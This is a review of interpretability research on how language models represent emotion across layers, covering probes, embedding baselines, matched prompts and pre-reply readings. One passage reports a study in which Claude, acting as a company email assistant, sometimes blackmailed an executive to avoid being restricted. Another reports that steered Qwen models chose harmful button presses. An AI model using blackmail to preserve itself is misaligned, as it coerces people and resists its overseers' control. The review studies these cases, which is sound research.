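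After cleaning, all six embedding tables show the same pattern of moderate valence and weak arousal. In the two smaller sizes, though, valence appears on the first component only after cleaning. Cleaning only removes three directions from the table vectors, which can't create information, so valence must have been in the raw vectors too, but something else varied more. Hollowell suggests this was general token statistics, such as word frequency or formatting, but did not measure what the three directions contain.

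The first component does not capture valence in the raw vectors but does after a small change, so a low correlation does not necessarily mean that valence is absent. The same applies to arousal, which was harder to detect in every table after cleaning.

The correlation with arousal at two thirds of depth seems to rise with model size, but this may be an effect of which layer Hollowell chose. In the 2B base model, moving from layer 17 to layer 18 of 26 (65% to 69% of depth) raises the correlation from 0.50 to 0.66, almost the value at 27B. The second and third components together predict arousal about equally well in all six models (0.73 to 0.75).

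Instruction tuning hardly changes the pattern of cosines, especially in the early layers. Hollowell compared the base and tuned versions of each model layer by layer, and in the first third of each model, the two versions' cosines correlated at 0.99 or higher on average. Findings about the early layers of a base model in this family should therefore largely apply to the corresponding chat model.

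The finding that early layers add little may still be specific to the 27B models. Hollowell looked for the first layer at which similarity to the two-thirds layer reaches 0.97 and stays there for three layers. In the 27B models that is layer 23, halfway through. The smaller models get there about a quarter of the way through, at layer 7 of 26 (27%) in the 2B models and layer 9 or 10 of 42 (21 or 24%) in the 9B models. He didn't report how closely the smaller models' embedding tables already match the later map, so it is unclear how much their early layers contributed to this similarity. The models also differ in more than size, since Google trained the 2B and 9B versions to imitate a larger model and the 27B version from scratch.

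### Matching emotions by counting words

The follow-up also tested whether the maps of different models correspond. Hollowell took about four fifths of the emotions, found the rotation and single scaling factor that best align one model's vectors with another's, and applied them to the vectors for the remaining emotions. He then checked whether the nearest of the 171 vectors in the target model was the one for the same emotion. Two thirds of the way through the models, it almost always was, including for all 171 emotions between the 2B and 27B base models.

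The mapping also worked for every emotion in all thirty pairings when he used only the embedding tables. The formula for table vectors suggests that this is because all six models split text into the same tokens and received the same stories, which makes every f_e(w) identical across the six. The emotions then correspond as long as the tables place words in roughly the same arrangement. The mapped vectors fit slightly less well than at two thirds of depth, with median cosines of 0.94 to 0.96, compared with 0.97 to 0.98.

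In a harder version of the test, Hollowell divided the 100 story topics into two sets of 50 and built the source vectors from one set and the target vectors from the other. The models' vectors matched the correct emotion 87 to 92% of the time, compared with 0.6% for guessing.

He gave the same task to a bag-of-words baseline, which uses no language model or rotation and describes each emotion only by how often words occur in its stories. It matched emotions across the two sets of topics 88% of the time in both directions, about as well as vectors from two thirds of the way through a language model. Removing single-word emotion names did not change the baseline's result.

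This is the clearest evidence so far of how well vocabulary alone can distinguish the emotions. Claude's stories about stubborn characters use recognisably different words from its stories about nervous ones, whether the topic is an eviction or a fence. A model that matches emotion vectors, in early or late layers, therefore hasn't necessarily interpreted the stories. The result also doesn't show that the models rely on vocabulary alone, since they could solve the task in other ways. The task again uses averages, here over 600 stories per emotion, which makes it much easier than classifying one short text.

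### Emotion words that are readable at layer 0

Hollowell's other measure of depth is the logit lens. In all six models, he took the 140 emotions whose name is a single token and ranked each name among the 256,000 tokens.

In the 2B and 9B models, the median word's rank was already between 3,700 and 5,100 after the first block (numbered layer 0). In the 27B models it was about 128,000 at that point, no better than chance, and it first fell below 10,000 at layer 23, the same layer at which the map settles. That match depends on the threshold, since the median word doesn't enter the top 1,000 until layer 29 (63% of depth).

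It would be easy to read the result for the small models as a sign that they are preparing to name the emotion from the very first layer. The way Gemma stores its vocabulary suggests a simpler explanation. The Gemma 2 models use the same table to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. If the first block changes the emotion vector only a little, and leaving the normalisation step aside, the score for an output token t is roughly

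score(t) ≈ Σ_w [ f_e(w) − f̄(w) ] · E(w)·E(t)

The product E(w)·E(t) tends to be large when w and t are related words. "Afraid" then scores well because its embedding resembles those of "trembling" and "scream", which Claude often uses in stories about frightened people. The lens would be comparing input words with each other, and a good rank would again reflect the vocabulary of the stories.

The shared table can't be the whole explanation, because the 27B models also share theirs and start at chance. The normalisation step doesn't explain this either, since they still start at chance without it. The first block of the larger models may move the vectors much further from the embeddings. Hollowell also lists as a possible cause that one activation coordinate at 27B (number 4,140) is far larger than the rest.

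A simple check would be to apply the lens to the table vectors themselves. If emotion words rank highly there in all six models, the first block of the 27B models must make them unreadable. If they rank highly only in the small models, the difference comes from the tables. Hollowell has released the table vectors, so this check would not require running the models again. For the layers in between, he proposes a tuned lens.

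In the small models, positive emotion words are easier to read at layer 0 than negative ones, with median ranks of 1,000 to 1,900 against 6,700 to 11,300. Differences in word frequency don't explain this, but the choice of emotions might. The list leans towards unpleasant emotions, so the grand mean subtracted from each vector is closer to the negative ones, and positive emotions may stand out more clearly after the subtraction. By the last layer, negative words rank slightly higher than positive ones in all six models.

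### Two models with opposite profiles

Results from two other models don't fit this picture at first sight. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* computed vectors for the same 171 emotions in Google's Gemma-4-E4B, which has 42 layers, and in Apertus-8B, which has 32. Each model processed two sets of stories, one written by Gemma and the other by Apertus. The table shows the correlation between the first component and valence at roughly matching depths.

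| Depth | Gemma-4-E4B, Gemma's stories | Gemma-4-E4B, Apertus's stories | Apertus-8B, Gemma's stories | Apertus-8B, Apertus's stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% (layers 4 and 3) | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| About 25% (layers 11 and 8) | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 38% (layers 16 and 12) | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 50% (layers 21 and 16) | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| About 71% (layers 30 and 23) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
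| About 96% (layers 40 and 31) | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

On Gemma's own stories, Gemma-4-E4B has a strong valence component within the first tenth of its layers. The component's correlation with valence peaks at 0.83 in layer 16, then drops to 0.14 in layer 17. In Apertus, the first component hardly tracks valence until after the midpoint, then tracks it strongly through the last layer.

These figures probably measure which direction varies most, rather than how much the models represent valence, so the difference may be less dramatic than it looks. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation on Apertus's stories jumps from 0.06 at layer 12 to 0.79 at layer 13. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so it would be odd for valence to be missing at one layer and dominant at the next. Two components of similar size could much more easily swap ranks.

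The study's own comparison of whole maps supports this reading. It used linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a method related to representational similarity analysis, in which a score of 1 means that two maps have the same arrangement. The score never fell below 0.73 between any two layers of Gemma-4-E4B, and it did not change abruptly where the valence correlation collapsed. The study concludes that the valence information survives the collapse.

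The early figures for Apertus change suspiciously little. On Gemma's stories, the correlation stays between 0.0894 and 0.0895 from layer 3 to layer 8. Some fixed pattern seems to dominate the first component in these layers, perhaps a single huge coordinate like the one in Gemma 2 27B. Unlike Hollowell, the study averaged over all tokens, including the first, where many language models have extremely large activations. A first component made of such values could fail to reflect valence even if the model represents it. A probe trained on the early Apertus layers would show whether they encode valence.

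Another problem is that the study used only nine stories per emotion, compared with Hollowell's 1,200. If the stories vary to a similar degree, chance errors in each average are about √(1,200/9) = 11.5 times as large. Nine stories also can't cover 100 topics, so the topics differ between emotions, and subtracting an average no longer cancels them. The leading components may therefore partly reflect which topics each emotion happened to get.

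The study's most striking result is that the valence axis seems to point in different directions at different layers, but this may also be due to the small number of stories. In Gemma-4-E4B, the axes at consecutive layers had a cosine of at most 0.55, even on the cleaner set of stories. In Apertus on its own stories, no two layers had axes with a cosine above 0.49. If the axis really does change this much, a direction found at layer 16 is a poor guide to layer 20, for reading or for steering. But in the later Apertus layers, the correlation with valence stays near 0.75 from one layer to the next, which would be surprising if the axis changed so much each time. Noisy estimates could produce low cosines even if the axis were fairly steady.

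The early valence peak in Gemma-4-E4B also has no embedding-table baseline. The correlation of 0.67 at layer 4 is higher than any Hollowell found in an embedding table, but he used different stories and models, so the peak could still come mostly from the words themselves.

### Whether the later map grows out of the table

Valence correlates with human ratings at about 0.5 in the cleaned Gemma 2 tables and above 0.7 two thirds of the way through the layers. Hollowell says it is an open question whether the layers strengthen the table's valence direction or build a different one that also follows human ratings. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so the two directions share a coordinate system, and their cosine would be easy to compute from his released vectors. A cosine near 1 would mean that the later layers amplify an association already attached to individual words, while one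 near 0 would suggest that they compute valence in some other way, presumably with more use of context.

Even a value near 1 wouldn't show that the later layers depend on the table's direction, because two similar directions can have separate causes. Showing dependence would require removing the direction at the start and measuring valence in the later layers.

Testing in several languages is another way to check whether emotion directions depend on particular words. In *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2026), Reichman, Avsian and Heck found a small set of emotion directions that, according to Hollowell's summary, carried over between datasets, languages and model families. The two leading directions resembled valence and dominance, the degree to which someone feels in control. Transfer between languages rules out a simple list of English words as the explanation, because such a list wouldn't work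 on French text. It doesn't rule out the embedding table, which may store "triste" close to "sad". To rule that out, a researcher would have to build directions from the table in one language, test them in another, and see whether directions from the early layers do any better.

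## Tests with texts that separate wording from emotional meaning

Sad texts usually contain sad words, so a probe can classify them well from those words alone. Researchers can break this link by changing the meaning while keeping the words nearly the same, or by removing the words that name the emotion while keeping the emotion itself.

### What each design can show

"The doctor said the lump was cancer, not a cyst" is terrible news, and "The doctor said the lump was a cyst, not cancer" is a relief. Both sentences contain the same words, so their averaged token embeddings are identical. If an early layer holds only word-level affect, meaning that each token carries only the associations of its own word, its average won't distinguish them either. Mixing in earlier words with more weight on recent ones would not help, because the good news ends in "cancer" and would look worse than the bad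 news.

Most matched prompts differ in a single word and are identical after it. A layer that represents only individual words should show no difference at the later, shared words, so any difference there must have come through attention. That difference may only be a copy of the changed word's own pleasantness, so the test is stronger when the changed word has no emotional association.

Removing emotion words from a text is a weaker test of the early layers, because words that suggest an emotion, such as "urn" and "eviction", remain. A probe that still works on such texts does not rely only on a short list of emotion names, but it may rely on other words.

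### Matched prompts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues tracked their emotion vectors at each token and at different layers while Claude processed closely matched prompts. In one pair, a user has been married for ten years and says things have lately been "really hard" or "really good". In both versions, the user then announces the same anniversary party. At "hard" or "good", the difference between the versions along the "happy" vector is largest in the early layers. During the party announcement, the difference nearly disappears in the early layers but persists in the late layers, where it peaks at "throwing" and is low afterwards.

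The early-layer results here are what we would expect from layers that represent meaning at the word level. The late-layer results are harder to interpret because "hard" and "good" themselves have unpleasant and pleasant connotations, which the late layers could carry forward without relating them to the party.

Another pair of prompts avoids this problem because the two differ in only one digit. A user says they feel great and their pain is gone after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol, and asks for help getting more. The higher dose is life-threatening. At the digit, the early layers show no clear systematic difference. In the late layers, the "terrified" vector is more active for 8,000 mg, although the user is equally cheerful in both versions. Neither "1" nor "8" is frightening by itself, so the model must have combined the digit with the rest of the message. This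 is strong evidence of contextual processing, but it comes from one drug and two doses.

Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote 16 scenarios in which two people have different emotions and a later sentence refers to both again. For instance, Anna might be calm and Maria furious, with "her" later referring to Anna. At such a reference, the reading on the vector for that person's emotion is low in the early layers and rises in the later ones, while the reading for the other person's emotion stays low. Both emotion words come before the reference, so a simple mixture of earlier words would raise both readings. To raise only the correct one, the model has to link each emotion to the right person, and the readings indicate that this happens in the later layers.

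### Negation

The remaining matched prompts compare a user who feels an emotion with one who does not. At the emotion word, the early layers give similar positive readings in both cases. By the late layers, the reading for the negated version drops to near zero.

The early layers already differ between the two versions at "now", the last word of the user's statement. This is the only result from the four tests that conflicts with the idea that early layers encode only word-level meaning. However, the difference may not involve any processing of negation. If "not" has a slightly unpleasant association, mixing it in with the other words would be enough to lower the reading at "now". A sentence such as "I'm not at home and feeling happy now" would help to test this, because it contains "not" but still says that the speaker is happy.

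Double negatives also help to separate the two explanations. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) included some among 27 examples for GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. They found a direction that separates positive from negative words and measured where the negated word fell along it. "Fail" in "You never fail" and "doubt" in "Don't doubt it" were on the negative side in the first couple of layers and on the positive side a few layers later. Adding the negative associations of "never" to those of "fail" should move the word further to the negative side, so a sum of word associations can't explain the reversal.

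Between layer 1 (8% of depth) and layer 10 (83%), the reading reversed in 78 to 100% of the examples, depending on how the researchers found the direction. These figures don't show at which layer the reversal happens. But in a 12-layer model, "a few layers" could mean the end of the first quarter or soon after, which is earlier than "late layers" suggests in the Claude study.

### From the current word to the coming text

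Sofroniew and colleagues describe two stages after the word associations of the first layers. Early-middle layers represent the emotion of the phrase around the current token, termed a "sensory" representation. Middle-late layers represent the emotion relevant to the upcoming text, termed an "action" representation. Even the later representations are local, because they follow the current or upcoming phrase rather than a character's underlying state at every token.

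The matched prompts are better evidence that early and late layers differ than of exactly where the boundaries lie. Anthropic compared emotion maps using only layers from a central portion of the model. If the plots for the matched prompts cover the same range, their "early" layers may not include the model's first few. A probe trained on the words that the marriage prompts share might also find a difference at layers where the "happy" vector shows almost none.

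### Sentiment stored at commas and names

Tigges and colleagues studied positive and negative sentiment in GPT-2 and in Pythia, another family of open models. They computed sentiment directions from template reviews of the form "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it." In GPT-2 small's first layer, five ways of computing the direction gave similar results, with cosines between 0.73 and 0.99. Tokens from ordinary web text that scored at either extreme were mostly positive or negative words. GPT-4, given a few words of context, classified them the same way as the direction did in 78 to 89% of cases. A first-layer direction can therefore track the sentiment of individual words quite well.

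Deeper in the network, sentiment also appears at neutral words. When GPT-2 small completes a template review, two attention heads in layer 7 (58% of depth) write sentiment to the last occurrence of "movie", and later heads read it from there. Tigges and colleagues call this summarization and also found it at punctuation marks and names.

"Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models" tested the importance of the sentiment direction on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Removing the direction at every token eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy, and removing it only at commas eliminated 36%. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the model must be collecting sentiment there and using it later. But it could be collecting a simple tally of the preceding words, so the large loss at commas doesn't show that the model interprets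 the whole clause.

In Pythia 1.4B, Tigges and colleagues also replaced only the part of the activation along the sentiment direction, using the value from a phrase with the opposite sentiment. With a direction trained specifically to change the output, this reversed the model's sentiment classification for 53.5% of treebank pairs, compared with 17.4% for the ordinary difference of means and 0.6% for a random direction. Directions learned from the templates carried over to the treebank best near the middle of the network. They take this as a sign that the direction is more than a feature of the token embeddings, since they would have expected such a feature to carry over best in the first or last layer.

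### The same event in different tones

A sentiment direction may also depend on how a text expresses good or bad news. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, tested this with 221 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. GPT-4o wrote a positive and a negative version of each event in four tones and for four audiences, 3,536 texts in all. For event s and usage u (a tone or an audience), Du and colleagues calculated the difference at each layer:

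Δ(s,u) = h(positive text) − h(negative text)

They averaged these differences over the training events to get one shared sentiment direction. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the average difference for each group of new texts was almost parallel to this direction, with median cosines of 0.953 to 0.975. But for individual pairs, the shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of the difference between bad and good news, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.41 to 0.55. The averages agree closely because features specific to individual pairs cancel out.

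What remained after Du and colleagues removed the shared direction still depended partly on usage. They could use it to identify the tone or audience of a new pair better than with shuffled labels. This was possible from the early-to-middle layers on at the last token, and became easier in the later layers with averages over all tokens. When they added the tone-specific parts to Llama's activations, blind judges preferred the results for the target tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and 98.7% of the outputs kept the requested sentiment.

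The design keeps the event the same but lets the wording vary. A formal complaint mentions "unnecessary delays", while a casual one says that people had to wait longer. Averaged token embeddings could therefore show a similar mix of differences, some shared across usages and some specific to one. In early layers, a probe trained on formal texts may do less well on casual ones, even if both share a sentiment direction.

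### Eight emotions without their names

In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote 96 short vignettes that convey eight emotions through situations and behaviour. One grief vignette describes a kitchen table set for two, with an untouched plate, cold coffee, a photograph and a small urn. Each emotion has three topics, and 96 neutral texts cover the same topics. Keeman probed six models at the colon after "Answer" in a prompt that asks which emotion the text expresses.

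The vignettes mostly avoid emotion words. Keeman checked them against lists of about 20 to 25 words for each of six emotions, and the "overwhelming majority" contained none, which implies that a few did. The lists don't cover the other two emotions, admiration and vigilance. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote every vignette alone, and no panel of readers confirmed the intended emotions.

The scores below are AUROC values. Detection means separating emotional from neutral texts, and it reached 0.999 or 1.000 in every model.

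| Model | Layer where detection reaches its ceiling | Naming one of eight emotions, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 6 of 16 (38%) | 0.954 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruct | 4 of 16 (25%) | 0.933 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 4 of 32 (13%) | 0.988 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 3 of 32 (9%) | 0.981 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 5 of 42 (12%) | 0.989 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruct | 4 of 42 (10%) | 0.987 |

The detection scores are the clearest early-layer result from texts of this kind. Five of the six models reach the ceiling within the first quarter of their layers. Keeman gives numerical naming scores only for the best layer, plots the rest, and places this ability in the middle to late layers. Naming reached 0.999 or 1.000 on ordinary texts that contain emotion words, so removing those words lowered the score by 0.01 to 0.07. Keeman compares the naming scores with a chance level of 12.5%, which applies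 to accuracy. The scores are AUROC, for which chance is 0.5, so 0.93 is less impressive than the comparison suggests.

A probe might have detected vivid writing instead of emotion. To check this, Keeman wrote 24 detailed but unemotional texts about subjects such as watchmaking and tidal flats. At layer 10 of the Llama-1B instruct model (63% of depth), the probe gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional and classified none as emotional. At layer 0, the average was 0.32, and some texts exceeded 0.5. The average did not fall below 0.17 until layer 7 (44%).

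The control therefore succeeds well after layer 4, where detection reaches its ceiling in this model. At layer 4, the probe may still rely partly on words that vivid neutral texts share with emotional ones. Keeman describes the layer 0 probe as effectively a bag-of-words classifier. Because every prompt ends in the same colon, layer 0 here must mean the output of the first block. Attention in that block apparently brings a rough mixture of the text's words to the colon.

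Keeman concludes that detecting emotion and naming it are separate mechanisms. The difference in scores could arise without separate mechanisms, because choosing among eight emotions is harder than telling emotional texts from neutral ones. Topic may also affect naming, since bereavement suggests grief more than rage. Keeman tested whether texts about the same emotion cluster across topics, but none of 48 tests was significant after correction, and the samples were too small for a negative result to mean much. Training on two grief topics and testing on the third would be more informative.

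Keeman also bases the case for two mechanisms on activation patching, which copied activations from a text with emotion words into the processing of a vignette. Patches from a different emotion succeeded in all 17 cases, compared with 75 to 87.5% for patches from the same emotion. Keeman infers that the patches carry a general signal that something emotional is happening, which helps the model name the vignette's own emotion. But the paper also defines success as a shift towards the emotion of the source text. By that definition, a rage patch that succeeds in a grief vignette has transferred rage, which would support the opposite conclusion. Under either interpretation, the results provide little evidence about the early layers, because the best ones came from layers between 56 and 81% of depth.

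### Pain against matched controls

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction specific to pain, which they define broadly enough to include grief and humiliation. They took the average activation for sentences about five kinds of pain and subtracted the average for five kinds of control sentence, including fear, other negative emotions and non-painful bodily sensations. In one version of the data, the pain and control sentences follow the same template and differ in one or two key words. The other version uses freer language.

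The direction separated pain from the controls with an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00 on held-out free sentences across 25 models, and 0.85 to 0.94 on the template sentences. Tagliabue and colleagues repeated the calculation with four sets of static word embeddings, averaging the word vectors in each sentence. On the free sentences, these averages reached 0.84 to 0.88, about three quarters of the way from chance to the language models' median of 0.98, so most of the separation can be achieved from the words alone, even with matched controls.

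Other tests are harder to pass by responding only to words. One set of sentences describes injuries but states that the person feels no pain. In every model, these "numb" sentences scored below painful ones but above the other controls, so the direction responds partly to injury. In another test, Tagliabue and colleagues rewrote 60 hostile messages so that users insulted themselves instead of the model, for instance by changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". The reading fell in 22 to 24 of the 25 models, depending on the type of message. It fell almost as much when they kept just the 41 pairs in which only the target of the insult changed. The insulting words were the same in both versions, so their associations can't explain the drop.

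These results don't show that the processing happens in early layers. Tagliabue and colleagues chose the layer with the best separation for each model, and considered it too late in the network for steering to have any effect. When they added the direction at an earlier layer, three Qwen models often pressed buttons with harmful consequences. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that such choices depend strongly on which button the prompt describes first, though adding the pain direction still produced more harmful choices than adding a random direction when the alternative was harmless. Removing the direction left the replies of 24 of the 25 models essentially unchanged.

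### Telling words

Texts written without emotion words often still contain words that suggest the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues used 12 scenarios that don't name the target emotion, but one mentions an eviction notice and another a dog that has passed away. In the scenario for "loving", the user even feels "grateful". Keeman's vignettes include the word "urn", which the fixed word lists could not detect. A classifier trained on the vignettes could learn such words.

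The results from static word embeddings on pain, and from word counts on Claude's stories, show that words such as "urn" matter in practice. Near-perfect detection at layer 4 is therefore possible even if that layer holds little more than the associations of such words.

Keeping the rest of the wording fixed avoids this problem, as long as the changed word isn't itself a clue. The tests with the Tylenol dose, the two people with different emotions, the redirected insults and the double negatives all meet this condition fairly well. In each test the model represents more than word associations, but the evidence comes mainly from later layers. The reversal of "fail" and "doubt" in GPT-2 is the most likely exception.

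Pairs such as the two sentences about the lump would directly test the first quarter of an open model. A probe on averaged token embeddings must score exactly 50% on them. If a probe at layer 5 of LLaMA-3.2-3B (18% of depth) scored well above 50% on new pairs with new vocabulary, the first layers would have to use word order to represent whether the news is good or bad.

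## Affect readable before the first word of the reply

A chat assistant's input always ends with a fixed marker that opens the assistant's turn. In Claude's case, the marker's last token is the colon after "Assistant", which comes after the user's message and before the reply. Because this token is the same in every conversation, any difference in the model's activations there between a message about a funeral and one about a wedding must have come from earlier tokens through attention.

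An emotion signal read before the reply begins could reflect the emotion of the user's message, an emotion word in the instructions, or the tone of the coming reply. It can't come from emotional words in the reply, because the model hasn't written any yet.

### An instructed emotion in LLaMA-3.2-3B

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write 160 everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome. This gave 480 descriptions without explicit emotion words. LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct generated six replies to each description, under instructions such as "Always reply in anger". GPT-4o-mini classified 98.85% of the 2,880 replies as having the requested emotion.

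The researchers then plotted the last input token's vectors in two dimensions, layer by layer. At layer 0, the six points for the same message overlap. Distinct clusters for the six emotions appear from layer 9 of 28 (32% of depth). By layer 12 (43%), anger lies close to disgust and sadness close to fear, while happiness and surprise stand apart. This arrangement holds in the later layers.

The emotion clusters become visible on a plot at layer 9, but a probe can find them much earlier. A two-dimensional plot mostly shows the largest differences, and the 480 messages differ from one another far more than the six versions of each message, which differ by only one word of instruction. After Wang and colleagues subtracted the average over the six versions of each message, their linear probe separated the emotions perfectly even at layer 0, the output of the first block.

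The instruction therefore has a detectable effect at the last token almost immediately, and by layer 9 the effect is large enough to distinguish from the differences between messages.

Perfect separation at layer 0 is weak evidence of emotion-like features, because the six prompts differ only in the emotion word, so whatever remains after the subtraction comes from that word. "Always reply in French" and "Always reply in German" would probably be just as easy to tell apart. The neighbouring clusters at layer 12 are also inconclusive, because the words "anger" and "disgust" are themselves related.

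The experiment also can't separate the instruction from the reply's tone, because the two almost always match. The plots include only successful replies. They leave out about 33 cases, a small part of the sample, in which the instruction called for an emotion such as anger and the model wrote something else. The position of those cases on the plot could have indicated whether the clusters follow the instruction or the upcoming text.

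### The colon before Claude's reply

Sofroniew and colleagues chose eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from the assistant's. In one, the user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended. In another, the user complains that Claude's last response was useless. Every message ends with "What do you think?" At a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, the researchers read their emotion vectors at the full stop before that question and again at the colon just before the reply.

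Emotion vector readings at the user's full stop were only weakly correlated with those at the colon just before Claude's reply (r = 0.11). The "loving" vector rose at the colon in all eight cases, whatever the user's mood. The researchers also averaged the readings over the first 20 tokens of each reply. These averages correlated at 0.87 with the colon readings and at 0.59 with the full stop readings.

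The colon's vector determines the probabilities for the next token, but it probably doesn't merely reflect an emotional first word, because six of the eight replies begin with "I" and the other two with "That's". Their tone only becomes apparent later. For example, "I'm concerned about this decision" and "I appreciate you being direct with me" both begin with "I".

Still, eight prompts is a small sample. Each prompt provides readings on several emotion vectors, but those readings aren't independent. If each prompt counted as one observation, the 95% interval would run from about 0.43 to 0.98 for the colon and from −0.20 to 0.91 for the full stop. The difference between 0.87 and 0.59 could then easily be due to chance.

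The three correlations also fit together poorly. If they all came from the same set of readings, the colon and the full stop together would explain this share of the variation in the replies:

(0.87² + 0.59² − 2 × 0.87 × 0.59 × 0.11) / (1 − 0.11²) ≈ 1.00

Nearly perfect prediction from two tokens is implausible, so the 0.11 may come from a different selection of emotion vectors than the other two figures.

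Part of the 0.87 correlation may also come from Claude's usual tone rather than from individual prompts. If Claude's replies are almost always warm and rarely furious, "loving" will score high and "furious" low at nearly every colon and in nearly every reply. Pooling the emotions would then produce a high correlation even if the researchers paired each colon with the reply to a different prompt. Running that comparison would show how much of the 0.87 depends on the particular conversation.

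Readings at the colon also tracked later behavior in a test where Claude, playing a company's email assistant, could blackmail an executive to avoid being restricted. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote six versions of the prompt and ran each fifty times on an earlier snapshot of the model. The "desperate" reading tended to be higher, and the "calm" reading lower, for versions that led to more blackmail. But the colon's vector is identical in all fifty runs of a version, and some versions led to blackmail in only some runs. The reading can therefore indicate how likely blackmail is, but not whether it will happen in a particular run.

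### Early in the text, late in the layers

All these Claude readings come from two thirds of the way through the model, so they are early in position but not in depth. The matched prompts in the previous section give some idea of what happens at other depths. When the Tylenol dose is dangerous, the "terrified" vector is higher at the colon, where the reply begins, and the difference peaks in the late layers. The early layers already show the difference between feeling an emotion and not feeling it at the last word of the user's statement, but that difference also reaches the colon only in later layers.

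A comparison with the base model, before its training as an assistant, gives weaker support. Sofroniew and colleagues read the same vectors at the colon in both versions and found that the versions differed more in later layers. They take this as consistent with later layers reflecting the tone of the planned reply, which assistant training is meant to change. However, small changes in every layer would also add up through the network, even if no layer represented the reply's tone.

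Layer-by-layer probes on open models fit this order. Zhang and Zhong found that, a quarter of the way through the layers, probes can already read much about the text's emotion from the last token. The influence of the coming answer grows in later layers.

The evidence therefore indicates that the emotion of the text a model has read is available in early layers, and that the tone of its reply becomes readable in later layers, but still before the model has produced a word. The evidence for early availability is much stronger, since it comes from several models and thousands of texts. For the reply's tone, the best evidence is a handful of prompts in one model, and nobody has measured the earliest layer at which a trained probe could predict it.

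Other properties of a reply can be predicted before its first word. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks on the activations that prompts produced in eight open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The networks predicted, among other things, the length of the reply, which of four animals a story would feature, and whether the answer to a hard multiple-choice question would be correct. Their predictions were also better than chance on prompts from a dataset they weren't trained on. None of the tasks involved emotion.

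The best layers for these predictions depended on the property. Length was hard to predict in the early layers and easiest in the middle ones. The choice of animal became predictable in the late layers. The correctness of an answer was about equally predictable at all layers except the first few.

One possible reason is that correctness depends largely on the difficulty of the question, which is a property of the text, while the model chooses the animal. If so, tone should behave more like the animal when the model could answer in more than one tone, such as responding to an insult with either calm or irritation. When the message practically dictates the tone, a probe might predict it early from the message alone. Dong and colleagues always took the most probable next token, which makes the whole reply a fixed consequence of the prompt. A successful prediction therefore doesn't by itself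 show that the model has formed a plan, because the prompt's words alone may be enough to predict the reply.

### The search for a lasting emotional state

An assistant might also carry an emotional state throughout a conversation, as a person who has received bad news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion vectors track only the emotional content of the current or upcoming phrase, so the researchers trained a separate probe to look for a lasting state.

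Five kinds of dialogues and stories were generated, each with a preamble that gives a character one of 15 emotions. A logistic regression trained on the activations during that character's turns predicted the emotion in a held-out tenth of the texts with accuracy well above chance, which is 0.07.

| What the character does after the preamble | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 0.71 |
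| Hides it behind a different emotion | 0.76 |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 0.39 |
| Writes a story about characters with another emotion | 0.76 |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 0.83 |

The probe succeeded even when the character showed no sign of the emotion, which seems to be good evidence of a lasting state. But the same probe's strongest readings on ordinary documents had little to do with emotion. The researchers attributed this to overfitting.

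The held-out score couldn't reveal this, because the held-out texts came from the same five prompts as the training texts and shared their peculiarities. The most obvious is the preamble. The published prompts for hidden and unexpressed emotions require it to state the character's real emotion outright. Attention can retrieve the word "desperate" from the preamble at any later token, and a probe can learn to recognise the result, but most ordinary documents have no such preamble.

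The wording probably helped as well. In four of the five kinds of text, the same model wrote the preamble and what followed, knowing the character's real emotion. A secretly angry character may give shorter answers than a secretly frightened one, even if both are supposed to sound calm. For the neutral topics, the researchers started from existing dialogues and generated only the preamble, which left far fewer clues in the wording. Accuracy was lowest there, at 0.39, but that is still almost six times chance, so information about the emotion reaches the later, neutral words. Retrieval from the preamble would be enough to explain this.

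A vector's label can mislead readers about what the vector detects. In related work, Sofroniew and colleagues computed vectors from dialogues in which characters conceal an emotion, and labelled each vector by the concealed emotion. In ordinary documents, the "anger" vector was most active on statements such as "I am not angry", where the context suggests anger that the speaker doesn't express. They called these "emotion deflection" vectors and found that they had very low cosine similarity with the story-based vectors for the same emotions.

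Claude may still have a lasting representation of a character's emotion. It could be non-linear, in which case a linear probe would miss it. It could also be spread across the conversation in the keys and values, the vectors that attention stores for each token and reads later. The model could then retrieve the emotion when it becomes relevant, without carrying it in the residual stream at every token. This would fit the finding that a person's emotion reappears in the later layers when the text mentions them again. It would also explain how Zhang and Zhong could still read the user's emotion hundreds of tokens into a reply.

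### Readable but not reported

A state can be readable just before a reply without showing up in it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, researchers added directions for pain, sadness or fear to the activations of several models and asked the models to report on their state. The models didn't report the injected pain, but at the last token before the report, a linear probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98 to 100% accuracy. On the same transcripts without the injection, accuracy was 58 to 77%, so the probe wasn't relying only on words that the injection had changed.

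The high accuracy comes partly from the method, because a vector added to the residual stream stays there unless later layers cancel it. Even so, the result shows more clearly than the correlations at the colon before Claude's reply that a probe at the last prompt token can detect a difference that has little or no effect on what the model writes.

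## Whether adding or removing the directions changes what the model writes

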